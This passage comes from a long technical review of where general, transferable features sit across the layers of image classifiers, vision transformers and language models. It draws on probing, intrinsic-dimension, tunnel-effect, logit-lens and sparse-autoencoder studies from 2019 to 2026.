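| 6 | 0.94 | 0.31 | 0.71 | 74% |
| 12 | 0.92 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 74% |
| 18 | 0.91 | 0.34 | 0.72 | 78% |
| 24 | 0.94 | 0.47 | 0.70 | 90% |

To pass all tests, a feature also needed an explanation that linked its inputs to its effects. Layers 0 and 24 did best on this combined standard and layers 6 and 12 did worst, whereas middle layers scored highest on CE-Bench. The results differ because CE-Bench tests for a few features that respond to a story's meaning, while the other study tests for features that an agent can explain from input to output.

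### Why the best layer depends on what an explanation must predict

Many features at layer 0 respond to word fragments, capital letters or punctuation, so a short description is enough to predict when they will be active. But the 25 layers that follow can change their effects in ways that are hard to predict. Only one layer follows layer 24, and amplifying a feature there often makes a recognisable group of words more likely. One layer 24 feature responds to construction materials and promotes words such as "mortar" and "limestone".

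Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) explain in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* why the inputs of late features can be harder to describe. A description of the inputs has to approximate everything the model has computed up to that layer, while the feature's effect may still be simple. Their example is a feature in layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, a larger model with 42 layers. The feature makes the model produce words related to reputation, and it is active where such words are likely to come next. The passages that activate it have no simple property in common, and a description based on them scored only 0.6 on a test of identifying such passages.

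Paulo and colleagues therefore also score descriptions by a feature's effects. One language model writes text with and without an intervention on the feature. A second model reads both texts, and the score is how much the altered text raises the probability that the second model assigns to the description. The interventions must be equally strong for a fair comparison, because a strong enough intervention can force the first model to produce the same output every time, which is easy to describe whatever the feature normally does.

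The Gemma results only partly fit this explanation. Input descriptions were best at layer 0, but they improved again at layer 24 instead of getting steadily worse. Descriptions of effects scored twice as high at layer 24 as at layer 0 on the first attempt, but the scores were almost equal after revision. The effects of early features seem harder to discover, but not much harder to describe once the agent has enough evidence.

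### Do clean and messy layers take turns?

None of these results shows that networks alternate between general and task-specific features. The curve that looks most like alternation comes from Qwen3-1.7B, a second model that Liu and colleagues tested, with 20 features per layer. They ran the agent once without prior experience and once with lessons it had learned while explaining Gemma features.

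| Layer of Qwen3-1.7B | Describing effects, no prior experience | Describing effects, with lessons from Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| 7 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| 14 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| 21 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| 27 | 0.57 | 0.61 |

When the agent has no prior experience, the scores fall, rise, fall and rise again across the layers. When it has some, the drop from layer 14 to layer 21 shrinks from 0.15 to 0.03. The model and its features were the same both times, so most of the original drop came from the agent's limitations. The score at layer 7 is still low, but alternation would require more than one such dip.

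Gemma has a smaller dip at layer 12, and this one remains after revision. It is about 0.05 deep, with 50 features per layer. If individual features typically differ from their layer's average by 0.25, the standard error of the difference between two layer averages is also 0.05, so the dip may well be noise. An older explanation method also produced a dip at layer 12, but it used 100 of the same 250 features, so it isn't an independent replication.

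Automated labelling can also introduce a pattern across layers. *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) studies models that send each token to a few specialised subnetworks. Its labelling prompt includes the assumption that shallow layers hold surface features, middle layers hold abstract features and deep layers hold features tied to particular outputs. If the labels follow this pattern, the prompt may have caused it.

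InceptionV1 suggests a more plausible way for features to become less clear and then clearer again. Many neurons in its fifth layer respond to something between shapes and objects, while some later neurons are clear again, including one for dog heads. Something similar could happen wherever a network moves from one kind of feature to another. But Olah's group did not count the clear neurons in each layer, and they described single neurons rather than directions. A proper test would use the same method to score how clear the directions are at every layer.

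## 2019 to 2026: late layers of image networks fit the training objective

The late layers of an image classifier compress their inputs, keeping the differences between the categories in the training task and losing much of the variation within each category. Researchers first noticed this in the geometry of each layer's activations, and later measured how much it reduces performance on other tasks.

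### A hump in intrinsic dimension

Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019), in *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*, studied 14 image classifiers from three families: AlexNet, VGG and ResNet. They used TwoNN, which computes the intrinsic dimension *d* from μ, the distance to a point's second neighbour divided by the distance to its nearest:

d = 1 / (average of ln μ)

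The second-nearest neighbour is typically about 9% further away than the nearest when *d* is 12, but less than 1% further when *d* is 110, so high dimensions are hard to measure. Ansuini and colleagues treat their estimates above about 20 as lower bounds.

In every family, the dimension first rose with depth and then fell. In the VGG and ResNet networks, it peaked between 100 and 120 at a relative depth of 0.2 to 0.4, and by the last hidden layer it was between 12 and 25. That is close to the minimum of about ten dimensions needed to give each of the 1,000 categories its own binary code. Networks with a lower dimension in this layer made fewer errors on new images (correlation 0.94).

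The hump in dimension comes from training. The curve was flat in an untrained VGG-16, and the last hidden layer kept a high dimension when a network had to memorise random labels. The number of directions that hold 90% of the variance followed much the same curve before and after training, so it did not reveal this effect.

The early rise is harder to interpret. *Prune and distill* (2022) found a similar hump across four areas of the rat visual cortex and cites a conjecture that the rise comes from discarding simple information such as brightness and contrast. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) offers a possible reason why discarding information would raise the dimension. If points vary much more along one direction than along all the others, the estimate can be close to 1 no matter how many others there are. Suppose a set of photographs differs mainly in brightness.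 Once the early layers remove brightness, the other differences determine which points are neighbours, and the estimate rises. The rise therefore needn't mean that the network has added useful features.

The single hump isn't universal either. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) found one hump in the classifier ResNet152 but two in a large version of Image GPT, which is trained without labels to generate images. Neither result measures how general the features are.

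### Neural collapse

Researchers often continue to train a classifier after it has learned to classify all its training images correctly. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, examined what happens to the last hidden layer during this period. They trained VGG, ResNet and DenseNet networks on seven image datasets and found the same pattern throughout, which they call neural collapse:

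- The activations for all training images in a category converge on one point, the category's average.
- The category averages move as far apart as possible, at equal distances from their common centre and at equal angles to each other.
- The weights of the final classifier line up with these averages.
- The classifier ends up choosing whichever category has the nearest average.

With *C* categories, the cosine of the angle between any two averages approaches −1/(*C* − 1). The limiting angle is 120 degrees for three categories, whose averages form a triangle, and about 96 degrees for ten. The averages then span only *C* − 1 directions.

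Complete collapse would make the layer useless for any distinction within a category. If a network treats all dogs as one category, a probe on the collapsed layer could not tell a poodle from a bulldog. Real networks do not collapse completely, especially on new images. AIhub's *investigating neural collapse in deep classification networks* (2022), an interview about the work, reports that collapse also occurs on test images, but much more slowly. Papyan and colleagues found that accuracy on test images and resistance to small adversarial changes tended to improve as collapse progressed. The compression that could harm other tasks therefore helps the training task.

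### The tunnel effect

In *The Tunnel Effect* (2023), Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues showed that compression can extend over more than half of a network's layers. They trained multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), in which every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer; VGGs, which apply small filters in a plain sequence of layers; and ResNets, which add each block's input to its output. The training images came from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and CINIC-10, a larger dataset with ten categories.

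They fitted linear probes for the training categories at every layer and found the first layer where a probe reached 95% of the network's final accuracy. They called the layers up to that point the extractor and the remaining layers the tunnel. They repeated the analysis with a 98% threshold.

| Network | Training data | Layer reaching 95% | Relative depth | Layer reaching 98% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
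| MLP, 13 layers | CIFAR-10 | 4 | 0.31 | 5 |
| VGG-19 | CIFAR-10 | 7 | 0.37 | 7 |
| VGG-19 | CIFAR-100 | 8 | 0.42 | 8 |
| VGG-19 | CINIC-10 | 7 | 0.37 | 7 |
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-10 | 20 | 0.59 | 29 |
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-100 | 29 | 0.85 | 30 |
| ResNet-34 | CINIC-10 | 17 | 0.50 | 17 |

The boundary is clear in VGG-19 but depends on the threshold in ResNet-34, where it moves by nine layers for CIFAR-10.

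Inside the tunnel, probe accuracy on the training task barely improves, but the activations keep changing. In VGG-19, activations for the same category draw closer together and the categories move apart. Masarczyk and colleagues also estimated the rank of each layer's covariance matrix by counting the singular values that were at least a thousandth of the largest. In the MLP and VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10, the rank fell to about ten, the number of categories. This fall appeared within the first 75 training steps of VGG-19, whereas neural collapse develops late in training.

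To test generality, they took networks trained on CIFAR-10 and fitted new probes for ten categories from CIFAR-100. In most experiments, accuracy peaked at the last layer before the tunnel and then declined. VGG-19's accuracy also began to fall at about layer 7 on every other dataset they tested. It fell least on STL-10, which shares nine of its ten categories with CIFAR-10.

Masarczyk and colleagues also trained VGG-19 on five CIFAR-10 categories and then on the other five, which made it forget much of the first task. A new classifier for the first task reached 74.4% accuracy when attached to the end of the extractor, but only 56.1% when the activations also passed through a tunnel.

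ResNet-34 showed a reversal that resembles alternation. Its accuracy on other datasets declined inside the tunnel but spiked at layer 29, and so did the rank. Layer 29 ends the network's second-to-last stage, and the next stage uses smaller feature maps with more channels. The spike appeared on several datasets, so it probably isn't noise from one test. But it is confined to one layer at a stage boundary, so it may reflect the change in format between stages rather than a return to general features.

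### How universal is the tunnel?

In *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024) repeated the analysis with 64 networks. They trained 52 on ImageNet-100, a selection of 100 ImageNet categories, and the other 12 on CIFAR images. For each network, they fitted probes for the training categories and for eight other datasets, making 8,604 probes in total.

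They rejected the 95% rule because a network can lose generality before its training-task accuracy levels off. In one 17-layer VGG-style network, accuracy on other datasets started to fall at layer 9, but the 95% rule placed the start of the tunnel at layer 14. They used a direct measure of the loss instead:

accuracy retained = 100 × accuracy at last hidden layer / accuracy at best layer

A network that scores 60% at its best layer and 45% at its last hidden layer retains 75% of its best score. Of the 64 networks, 39 retained less than 80%, and four retained at least 95%. These counts don't show how common the effect is in practice, because the researchers chose the networks to cover many training conditions and trained half of them without data augmentation (random cropping and flipping of the images). The measured loss is also slightly too large, because the best of many noisy scores tends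 to be too high.

The comparisons between networks are more informative.

| Comparison | Accuracy retained |
|---|---|
| Without augmentation → with augmentation | 64.3% → 78.4% |
| VGG-style network with 11 layers → 17 layers | 89.2% → 69.4% |
| VGG-style networks that shrink feature maps early → later | 64.9% → 84.4% |
| VGG-style network with 11 layers → ResNet-34 | 87.2% → 62.8% |

The number of training categories had the largest effect on accuracy retained. With the training set fixed at 10,000 images, using 100 categories instead of 10 greatly weakened the tunnel. Adding more images per category made little difference. Larger images also helped, though their effect on accuracy retained was small.

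Harun and colleagues also tested eight widely used networks trained on all 1,000 ImageNet categories. Most had no tunnel, and the two ResNet-50 networks each had a weak one. They therefore propose that the extractor grows in proportion to the diversity of the training images and can fill the whole network. Their results support the claim that the extractor grows with diversity, but don't establish that the growth is proportional.

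A network without a tunnel may still have task-specific late layers. A linear probe on a layer benefits from all the processing up to that layer, and this benefit can outweigh a loss of general features.

The studies also found different results for the weights inside the tunnel. Masarczyk and colleagues saved a VGG-19 network after each of the two CIFAR-10 tasks and swapped the two networks' tunnels. Accuracy changed by less than half a percentage point, and they concluded that the tunnel compresses activations in much the same way for any task with the same number of categories. When Harun and colleagues tried this with ResNet-18 and two sets of 50 ImageNet categories, accuracy on the first task fell from 64.0% to 37.6% with small images and from 74.4% to 54.3% with large ones. The tunnel's activations were therefore specialised for the training categories in both experiments, but its weights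 were specialised only in ResNet-18.

### Spare layers and blocks

Masarczyk and colleagues attribute the tunnel to spare capacity. When they trained MLPs of different depths on CIFAR-10, the tunnel always began at layer 4, so adding layers only lengthened it. Shortened versions of VGG-19 were about as accurate as the full network unless they had fewer layers than its extractor.

However, resetting the tunnel layers of a full network to their starting values greatly reduced accuracy, even though their weights change little during training.

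Harun and colleagues agree that extra depth strengthens the tunnel, but they found that surplus parameters played a minor role compared with the training data. Their comparison of an 11-layer VGG-style network with ResNet-34 can't isolate the effect of parameters per training image, because the two networks also differ in depth and design. The tunnel's strength seems to depend on how many layers a network has beyond those its training task requires, and tasks with more categories require more layers.

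Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith had already reported in 2021 that very wide or deep ResNets contain blocks of consecutive layers with nearly identical representations. Masarczyk and colleagues found a similar pattern in an MLP with 12 hidden layers. They used centred kernel alignment, which scores how similarly two layers arrange the same inputs. The early layers differed considerably from each other, but the tunnel layers were much alike.

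Two layers can have a high similarity score without being equally general, because the score depends mostly on the directions with the most variation, and a layer may lose weaker directions that another task needs. If the layers in a block were identical, they would be equally general, so a block alone would not produce a second peak in generality.

### Perception Encoder: different tasks peak at different layers

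A classifier's training rewards it for ignoring differences within a category, so networks with other training objectives might keep general features through their last layers. *Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a vision transformer that Meta had trained on 5.4 billion pairs of images and captions, followed by 22 million captioned videos. Its contrastive training objective taught the model to produce similar vectors for an image and its own caption, and dissimilar vectors for an image and other captions.

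The largest version has 50 layers. Its output was excellent for matching images to category names, a task close to the training objective. For other tasks, Bolya and colleagues froze the model and compared its layers.

| Task | Best layer | Score at best layer | Score at last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking objects through a video | 32 | 56.8 | 42.8 |
| Estimating distance (error, so lower is better) | 39 | 0.249 | 0.309 |
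| Labelling every pixel | 44 | 41.5 | 38.6 |

Layer 47 worked best for answering questions about images. The model's general features are therefore spread over about 15 layers, and no single layer is best for every task.

Bolya and colleagues offer an explanation for the early peak for tracking. Up to layer 32, each patch of the image mostly takes in information from nearby patches. From layer 33, a few background patches become global tokens, which collect information about the whole image that all the other patches draw on. The tracking test compares patches between video frames without any trained layers on top, so it needs precise local information and can't use the global tokens. Tasks that depend more on the meaning of the image can use them and peak later.

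The best layer for a given task also varies between models. DINOv2-g learns from images alone with an objective that preserves spatial detail, and it tracks objects best at the last of its 40 layers. AIMv2-3B learns to produce captions and tracks them best at layer 13 of 24, scoring 54.7 there and 29.3 at the last layer. The models also differ in size and training data, so this comparison alone can't show that the objective causes the difference.

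In a more controlled experiment, the researchers used a smaller model and added improvements to the training method one at a time. Together, the changes raised the best layer's object detection score by almost 10 points. The last layer stopped improving after the first change, which was to increase the image size gradually during training. Larger batches and a higher learning rate helped the model fit the contrastive objective but did not improve the best layer. Fitting the training objective better therefore doesn't necessarily improve general features, even in the middle of the network.

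### Moving general features to the output

Bolya and colleagues then trained the network for a relatively short further period with a different objective. For language tasks, they removed the last three layers, connected layer 47 to a small language model, and trained the combined system to predict text on 70 million examples, including photographs, documents and videos. Afterwards, the last remaining layer worked best for every category of language task they tested, including locating a described object in an image, although the training data contained no examples of that task.

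For spatial tasks, they trained the last layer to reproduce the model's own activations at layer 41. This improved object detection, distance estimation and pixel labelling at the output, but the output still lacked the precise local information needed for tracking. They therefore added a second target from SAM 2.1, a model that outlines objects. SAM predicted an outline for each of 1,024 points on a grid, and Perception Encoder learned to match the similarities between image patches implied by these outlines.

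With both targets, tracking was best at the last layer, with a score of 61.5. The best layer for labelling pixels moved from 44 to 49. The error in estimating distance at the last layer fell from 0.309 to 0.275, but layer 39 of the original model still had a lower error, 0.249. The further training thus moved most of the useful features to the output, with some loss for estimating distance.

### LAYERSCOPE: from the first layer to the last

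In *LAYERSCOPE*, Arcos-Holzinger, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) compared the layers of seven models that process video. They averaged the activations at each layer and trained probes on eight examples per category. They used two datasets, UCF101, which covers a wide range of human actions, and Breakfast, which covers cooking activities.

| Model | Training | Layers tested | Best layer, UCF101 | Best layer, Breakfast |
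|---|---|---|---|---|
| PE-AV Small | contrastive, audio and video | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| PE-AV Large | contrastive, audio and video | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Gemma 4 | generating text | 42 | 14 | 15 |
| V-JEPA 2 | predicting video | 24 | 23 | 22 |
| X-CLIP | contrastive, video and text | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| LCO | producing embeddings | 36 | 34 | 36 |
| Qwen3-VL | producing embeddings | 28 | 28 | 28 |

An embedding is a vector that summarises an input for uses such as search or classification. Qwen3-VL and LCO learn to output embeddings, and their last layers are the best or nearly the best. Gemma 4 generates text, and its best layers come much earlier. On UCF101, its probe accuracy was 80.2% at layer 14 and 70.8% at the last layer.

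Arcos-Holzinger and colleagues suggest that the best depth depends on what a model learns to produce, but they call their results descriptive because the models also differ in design and training data. Their UCF101 results complicate the suggestion, since the PE-AV models do best at their first layer and X-CLIP does best at its last, although both have contrastive objectives. PE-AV has only four video layers, so its first layer is already at a relative depth of 0.25.

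How features are read out can matter even more than which layer they come from. Gemma 4's default output scored 18.8% on UCF101, while averaging the activations at its last layer scored 70.8%. A comparison that used only default outputs would have greatly underestimated how much information about actions the last layer contains.

The study also tested whether the shape of a layer's cloud of points predicts which layer performs best. Across classification and clustering tasks, the layer with the highest effective rank scored on average 1.43 percentage points below the best layer, compared with 2.49 points below for the last layer. Choosing layers by a version of effective rank based on squared singular values of standardised activations did worse than always choosing the last layer, scoring 3.99 points below the best. The correlation between a layer's local intrinsic dimension and its performance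 ranged from −0.94 to +0.96 depending on the model and task, so a hump in intrinsic dimension is a poor guide to where the general layers are.

### What decides where generality ends

The evidence is strongest that the training objective affects which layer has the most useful features. Bolya and colleagues moved these features to the output by changing an existing model's objective, which would not have worked if depth alone determined their location. Training data has a similar influence in classifiers, because a network that must separate more categories can discard fewer differences between images.

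Spare capacity mainly affects how many layers specialise. This is clearest in the MLP experiments, where every additional layer joined the tunnel. But a late decline can also happen without spare layers. Perception Encoder learned from billions of varied images, and its late layers still lost spatial detail because they summarised the whole image to match it with a caption.

The layer where the decline starts depends on the task used for testing. In Perception Encoder, it starts after layer 32 for tracking but only after layer 47 for answering questions. As in the transfer tests with similar and distant tasks, there is no single depth at which a network stops being general.

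## 2019 to 2026: language models share most in the middle layers

Studies since 2019 suggest that a language model's early layers mostly represent the wording of the input, its middle layers represent meaning in a form that serves many tasks, and its late layers prepare the next word. If so, generality rises to a single peak in the middle layers and then falls.

Researchers first studied this in BERT, a model that Google released in 2018. BERT learns to fill in missing words using the text on both sides of the gap. In 2019, Tenney, Das and Pavlick trained probes on its layers and found that word classes such as noun and verb could be read in the earliest layers, sentence structure in later ones, and which phrases refer to the same thing later still. Batra and colleagues, summarizing this and similar work, write that linguistic features were often easiest to read in the middle layers. Most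 current models predict each word from the preceding text alone, so researchers can also test how close each layer is to the model's final prediction.

### The logit lens

A language model makes its prediction by multiplying the final activations by an unembedding matrix, which has one row for each item in the vocabulary. In 2020, a blogger known as nostalgebraist applied this last step to earlier layers. The method, called the logit lens, is possible because every layer writes to the same residual stream, so a middle layer's activations have the same number of entries as the last layer's. If *h* is the residual stream after some layer and *U* is the unembedding matrix:

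prediction at that layer = softmax(*U* · norm(*h*))

Here norm rescales the activations as the model does before its real output, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. The usual measure of distance from the final prediction is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ P ln(P/Q), where P is the final probability of each word and Q is its probability at the earlier layer. If the model's output gives two words probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and a middle layer gives each 0.5, the divergence is about 0.37. It is zero when the two predictions are the same.

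The logit lens measures how far a layer has progressed on the training task, not how general its features are. A layer could represent a text's topic and tone very well and still produce nonsense through the lens, because it does not yet encode a next word in the format the output requires.

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, applied the lens to the GPT-2, Pythia and Phi model families. In each network, the prediction hardly moved towards the final one until about halfway through the layers.

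### Deleting, swapping and repeating layers

Lad and colleagues also tested how much a model depends on each layer and on the order of the layers. They ran four GPT-2 models with 12 to 48 layers and four Pythia models with 24 or 32 layers on a million tokens of varied text. In one test, they deleted a layer by letting the residual stream bypass it. In another, they swapped two neighbouring layers.

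The models kept 72 to 95% of their original prediction accuracy without retraining. Deleting or moving the first layer, however, left them almost unable to predict the next word, perhaps because this layer finishes turning tokens into usable vectors. Swapping the last two layers did similar damage in Pythia but much less in GPT-2.

In the middle of the network, swapping two layers did less harm than deleting one. If layer 12 would add nearly the same thing to the stream whether or not layer 11 had already run, their order hardly matters. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) also reports that deleting any single layer other than the first barely affects prediction. It compares this with an older result for image networks, which tolerate missing layers only if they have connections that bypass each layer.

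David Noel Ng instead added layers to Qwen2-72B, a large model from Alibaba, by running a block of seven middle layers twice in a row without changing any weights. The model's benchmark scores rose. For this to work, the block must be able to use its own output as input, which suggests that its layers share a common format. But this is one author's experiment on one model, and some of the gain may come from picking a block that happened to score well.

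None of these experiments measures generality directly. Neighbouring layers could share a format and all be specialised, like the similar layers in an image classifier's tunnel.

### Four stages of inference

From these tests and others, Lad and colleagues proposed that language models work in four stages.

| Stage | Where | What the layers do |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | first layers | combine neighbouring tokens into words and names |
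| Feature engineering | up to about the middle | build features from the context |
| Prediction ensembling | from about the middle | turn features into candidate next words |
| Residual sharpening | last few layers | remove features and candidates that are no longer useful |

The evidence for detokenization comes from attention heads, the parts of a layer that copy information from one token to another. Heads in early layers take much more of their information from the previous five tokens than heads in later layers do. One head in layer 2 of Pythia 2.8B combines the pieces of four-token words at each word's last token.

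For the last two stages, the researchers counted prediction neurons, which strongly raise the scores of a few vocabulary items and leave most others almost unchanged, and suppression neurons, which strongly lower the scores of a few. They calculated each neuron's direct effect on these scores by multiplying its output weights by the unembedding matrix. Prediction neurons appeared around the middle of the network and were most common at a relative depth of about 0.85. Suppression neurons then outnumbered them and were most common in the last few layers.

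These neurons seem to work in groups. Lad and colleagues trained probes on 32 of the most active prediction and suppression neurons in GPT-2 XL to detect when the next token would be "-ing". Probes that combined several neurons did better than any single neuron, and some were more accurate than the model's own top prediction. Working in groups would also help explain why deleting one layer does little damage, since the other layers still contribute to the prediction.

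The feature engineering stage matters most for generality, but it has the least direct support in this study. The lens shows that predictions of the next word improve little in these layers. The evidence that the layers build useful features comes mainly from earlier work by other researchers, who found that probes for facts such as places and dates improve quickly there. Lad and colleagues also warn that the boundaries between stages are fuzzy and that stages can overlap.

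### When meaning becomes readable

Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) give more direct evidence about the middle layers in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*. They studied five 32-layer models: Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Pythia-6.9B, OLMo-7B and OPT-6.7B. They gave each model 20-token extracts from books, Wikipedia and a large mixed collection, and recorded the activations of the last token, the only ones that can depend on the whole extract.

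They then estimated the intrinsic dimension of each layer with a method related to TwoNN that is less sensitive to noise because it compares distances to more remote neighbours. In four models, a phase of high dimension started at about layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20. In OPT, it ran from about layer 17 to layer 23. A second, usually smaller peak followed near the output.

The main peak depends on learned knowledge of language. Untrained models lacked it, and when the researchers shuffled the words of the text, the dimension stayed low across the layers. They trained probes at every layer to find out what changed during this phase.

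| What the probe had to detect | How accuracy changed with depth |
|---|---|
| Length of the sentence | fell sharply from about the start of the peak |
| Which words the sentence contains | fell as the dimension rose, then improved after the peak |
| Whether the word order is grammatical | reached its maximum, or nearly so, within the peak |
| Whether the sentence makes sense | the same |
| Whether two events are in a plausible order | the same |
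| Whether a film review is positive | levelled off within the peak and stayed high |
| Whether a comment is toxic | the same |

The first five are standard tests of what a model represents about a sentence, and the last two are practical tasks. The models had not trained specifically on either kind. Superficial information became harder to read at about the depth where grammar and meaning became easier. But accuracy on meaning and on the practical tasks generally rose and then leveled off in the late layers, so these results support only the rising half of the hump.

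The layers in this phase also resemble each other across models. Cheng and colleagues measured this with information imbalance. For each text, they found its nearest neighbour in one model's layer and checked how that neighbour ranked by distance in another model's layer. With *N* texts:

imbalance = 2 × (average rank) / *N*

The researchers set their limit for a close match at an imbalance of 0.1, which corresponds to an average rank of 500 among 10,000 texts. An unrelated layer would score about 1, because the average rank would be about 5,000. Layers within the high-dimensional phase consistently matched across models, though some layers outside it did too. Models with different designs and training data thus arrange texts similarly, as the natural abstraction hypothesis would predict. However, all five learned to predict the next word from large and probably overlapping collections of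 text, which could also explain the agreement.

Models whose peak started in an earlier layer tended to predict the next word better (the rank correlation between the peak's starting layer and the model's average error was 0.65). The 15 data points come from only five models, each tested on three collections, so one unusual model, such as OPT with its late peak, could strongly affect the correlation.

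### How much better is a middle layer than the last?

The best-known evidence for a full hump comes from *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025). They used each layer's output as an embedding and tested it on 32 English tasks from MTEB, a standard benchmark. Ten tasks involved classification, such as recognising the emotion in a message or what a bank customer wants. The others involved judging how similar two sentences are (nine tasks), grouping texts by topic (six), ranking texts by relevance (four) and identifying matching pairs (three).

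The models included BERT, the next-token predictors Pythia and Llama 3, and Mamba, which processes text with a running summary instead of attention. On nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last. The best layer beat the last by an average of 2 to 16 percentage points, depending on the model, and was often near the middle.

Skean and colleagues tried to explain this with seven measures that need no task labels. One, prompt entropy, measures how widely a single text's tokens spread out at a layer. It is the logarithm of the effective rank of a table with one row per token, calculated using squared singular values.

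The exponential of this entropy can never exceed ordinary effective rank, because squaring the singular values never raises effective rank. Skean and colleagues present a theorem with the inequality reversed. The error affects their theoretical link between the measures but not the benchmark scores.

In Pythia, prompt entropy dips in the middle layers, whereas Cheng and colleagues found that intrinsic dimension peaks there. The two results are compatible because prompt entropy compares tokens within a text and intrinsic dimension compares different texts. The tokens within each text could become more similar while the texts spread out in more directions.

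All seven measures were strongly associated with task performance across the layers of Pythia-410M. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because the model has only 24 layers and most quantities change smoothly with depth, so many pairs of curves will be correlated whether or not one explains the other. The best predictors also differed between Pythia and BERT. In text encoders, the layers that Batra and colleagues chose using entropy scored 0.29 points lower on average than the last layer.

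Skean and colleagues also compared five image transformers. AIM, which predicts an image one patch at a time, performed best at its middle layers, while accuracy in the other four rose through the last layer. They conclude that the middle peak comes from autoregressive training, in which a model predicts each item from the ones before it. This can't be the only cause, because BERT, which isn't autoregressive, also did better at an intermediate layer, as did Perception Encoder, which learned to match images with captions. The image test may also favour late layers in some models. It involved sorting images into ImageNet categories, which is close to the training task of ViT, one of the four models that improved through the last layer, because ViT had learned from labelled images.

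### The same concept in different languages

If middle layers represent meaning separately from wording, they should represent a word and its translation similarly. Riemenschneider and Frank (2025), in *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, tested this in BLOOM, a family of multilingual models, mainly in a version with 24 layers and 560 million parameters. For each of 200 concepts, such as "earthquake" and "joy", they collected English sentences that contained it and others that did not, then machine-translated them into other languages.

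For each concept and language, they ranked the neurons by how well their activations separated the two sets of sentences, and kept the top 500. Any two languages shared about 83 of these neurons, or a sixth. The model has on the order of 100,000 such neurons, so two random sets of 500 would share only two or three. Some of the overlap may come from names and numbers, which often stay the same in translation.

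The overlap was greatest in layers 10 to 17, at relative depths of about 0.4 to 0.7. Early layers also contained many neurons that detect concepts, but languages shared fewer of them. Those neurons probably respond to particular words or word pieces.

Riemenschneider and Frank also tested whether the shared neurons affect what the model writes. They fixed the 500 neurons for a concept at typical values and had the model generate text without a prompt. Early in training, neurons identified from Spanish text about earthquakes produced Spanish text about earthquakes. By the end of training, the same procedure mostly produced English text, still about earthquakes. The neurons had come to represent the concept without determining the language. Neurons identified from Swahili text, however, never led the model to write in Swahili.

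Probes for a text's language gave a less regular curve. In the fully trained model, a probe on a single token identified the language 57% of the time at layer 1. Accuracy rose until layer 5, fell until layer 14 and then recovered. This looks like alternation, but language is only one property of a text. A layer where the language is hard to identify may be more general for that reason. The later recovery fits a single hump of sharing in the middle layers, because a model must determine the language before it can choose the next word.

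### The same rule in different words

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, used a stricter test than translation. They made up short sequences that follow patterns such as ABBA, using two vocabularies with no words in common. For example, "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil" both follow ABBA. They trained a probe to recognise six such patterns in sequences from one vocabulary, then tested it on sequences from the other, so it could not succeed by memorising words.

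In Qwen3-8B, the probe transferred best in the middle layers. A second probe, used to identify the last visible word, did worse at about the same depth. Zhang and colleagues found the same general pattern in two other Qwen3 models, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3, though the depth varied.

Their probes used only what each layer adds to the residual stream. The low score for word identity therefore means that middle layers add little information about the word. That information could still be in the stream if earlier layers wrote it there.

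Zhang and colleagues tested whether the model depends on these layers by removing the contributions of individual layers and measuring how much the outputs of later layers changed. Removing middle layers had the largest effects. They also scored attention heads by comparing the information that pairs of heads carried jointly over time with the information each head carried separately. Heads with high joint scores were most common in the middle layers. Removing these heads first reduced Gemma 3's accuracy on school mathematics problems fastest. Removing the lowest-scoring heads first reduced it least, and removing heads in random order fell in between.

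The tests differ, so this result may not conflict with the finding that models tolerate the loss of a middle layer. Lad and colleagues removed one layer at a time and scored the next token. Zhang and colleagues removed more and more heads and scored the final answer to a multi-step problem, where one early mistake can make the later steps wrong. The results show that mathematical reasoning depends on the selected heads, but the researchers tested this separately from the transfer of rules between vocabularies, so we don't know whether these heads carry those rules.

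### A test with 25 models

The single-hump pattern fits less well in the broadest comparison, in which Batra and colleagues tested 25 models on 13 datasets. They found the best layer in each of 617 runs, where each run combined one model, dataset, readout and type of probe.

| Task | Best layer in first third | Middle third | Last third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying a text | 42% | 10% | 48% |
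| Classifying a pair of texts | 13% | 30% | 56% |
| Rating the similarity of two texts | 13% | 40% | 46% |
| Multiple-choice questions | 33% | 34% | 32% |
| All runs | 30% | 23% | 48% |

The best layer was in the middle third of the network in fewer than a quarter of the runs. For classification, the best layers were mostly either early or late, mostly because the runs used different readouts. Averaging over all tokens favours early layers, probably because individual words already reveal a lot about a text's topic or tone. A summary token first has to collect this information from the other tokens, which takes more layers.

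The readout also affected the best layer's score. For classification, averaging the tokens gave the highest score in 97% of comparisons with the same model, dataset and probe. It beat the summary token by 8 percentage points on average, so a poor readout can lower the score more than a poor choice of layer.

The best layer also depends on the training objective. Some of the models have an encoder, which reads the text, and a decoder, which writes the output. Among those trained to restore missing stretches of text, the best layer for classification was always in the first third. In models trained to produce sentence embeddings, it depended on whether the readout averaged over tokens or used only the last token. In one group of these models, the typical best layer was at a relative depth of 0.08 with the average and 0.83 with the last token.

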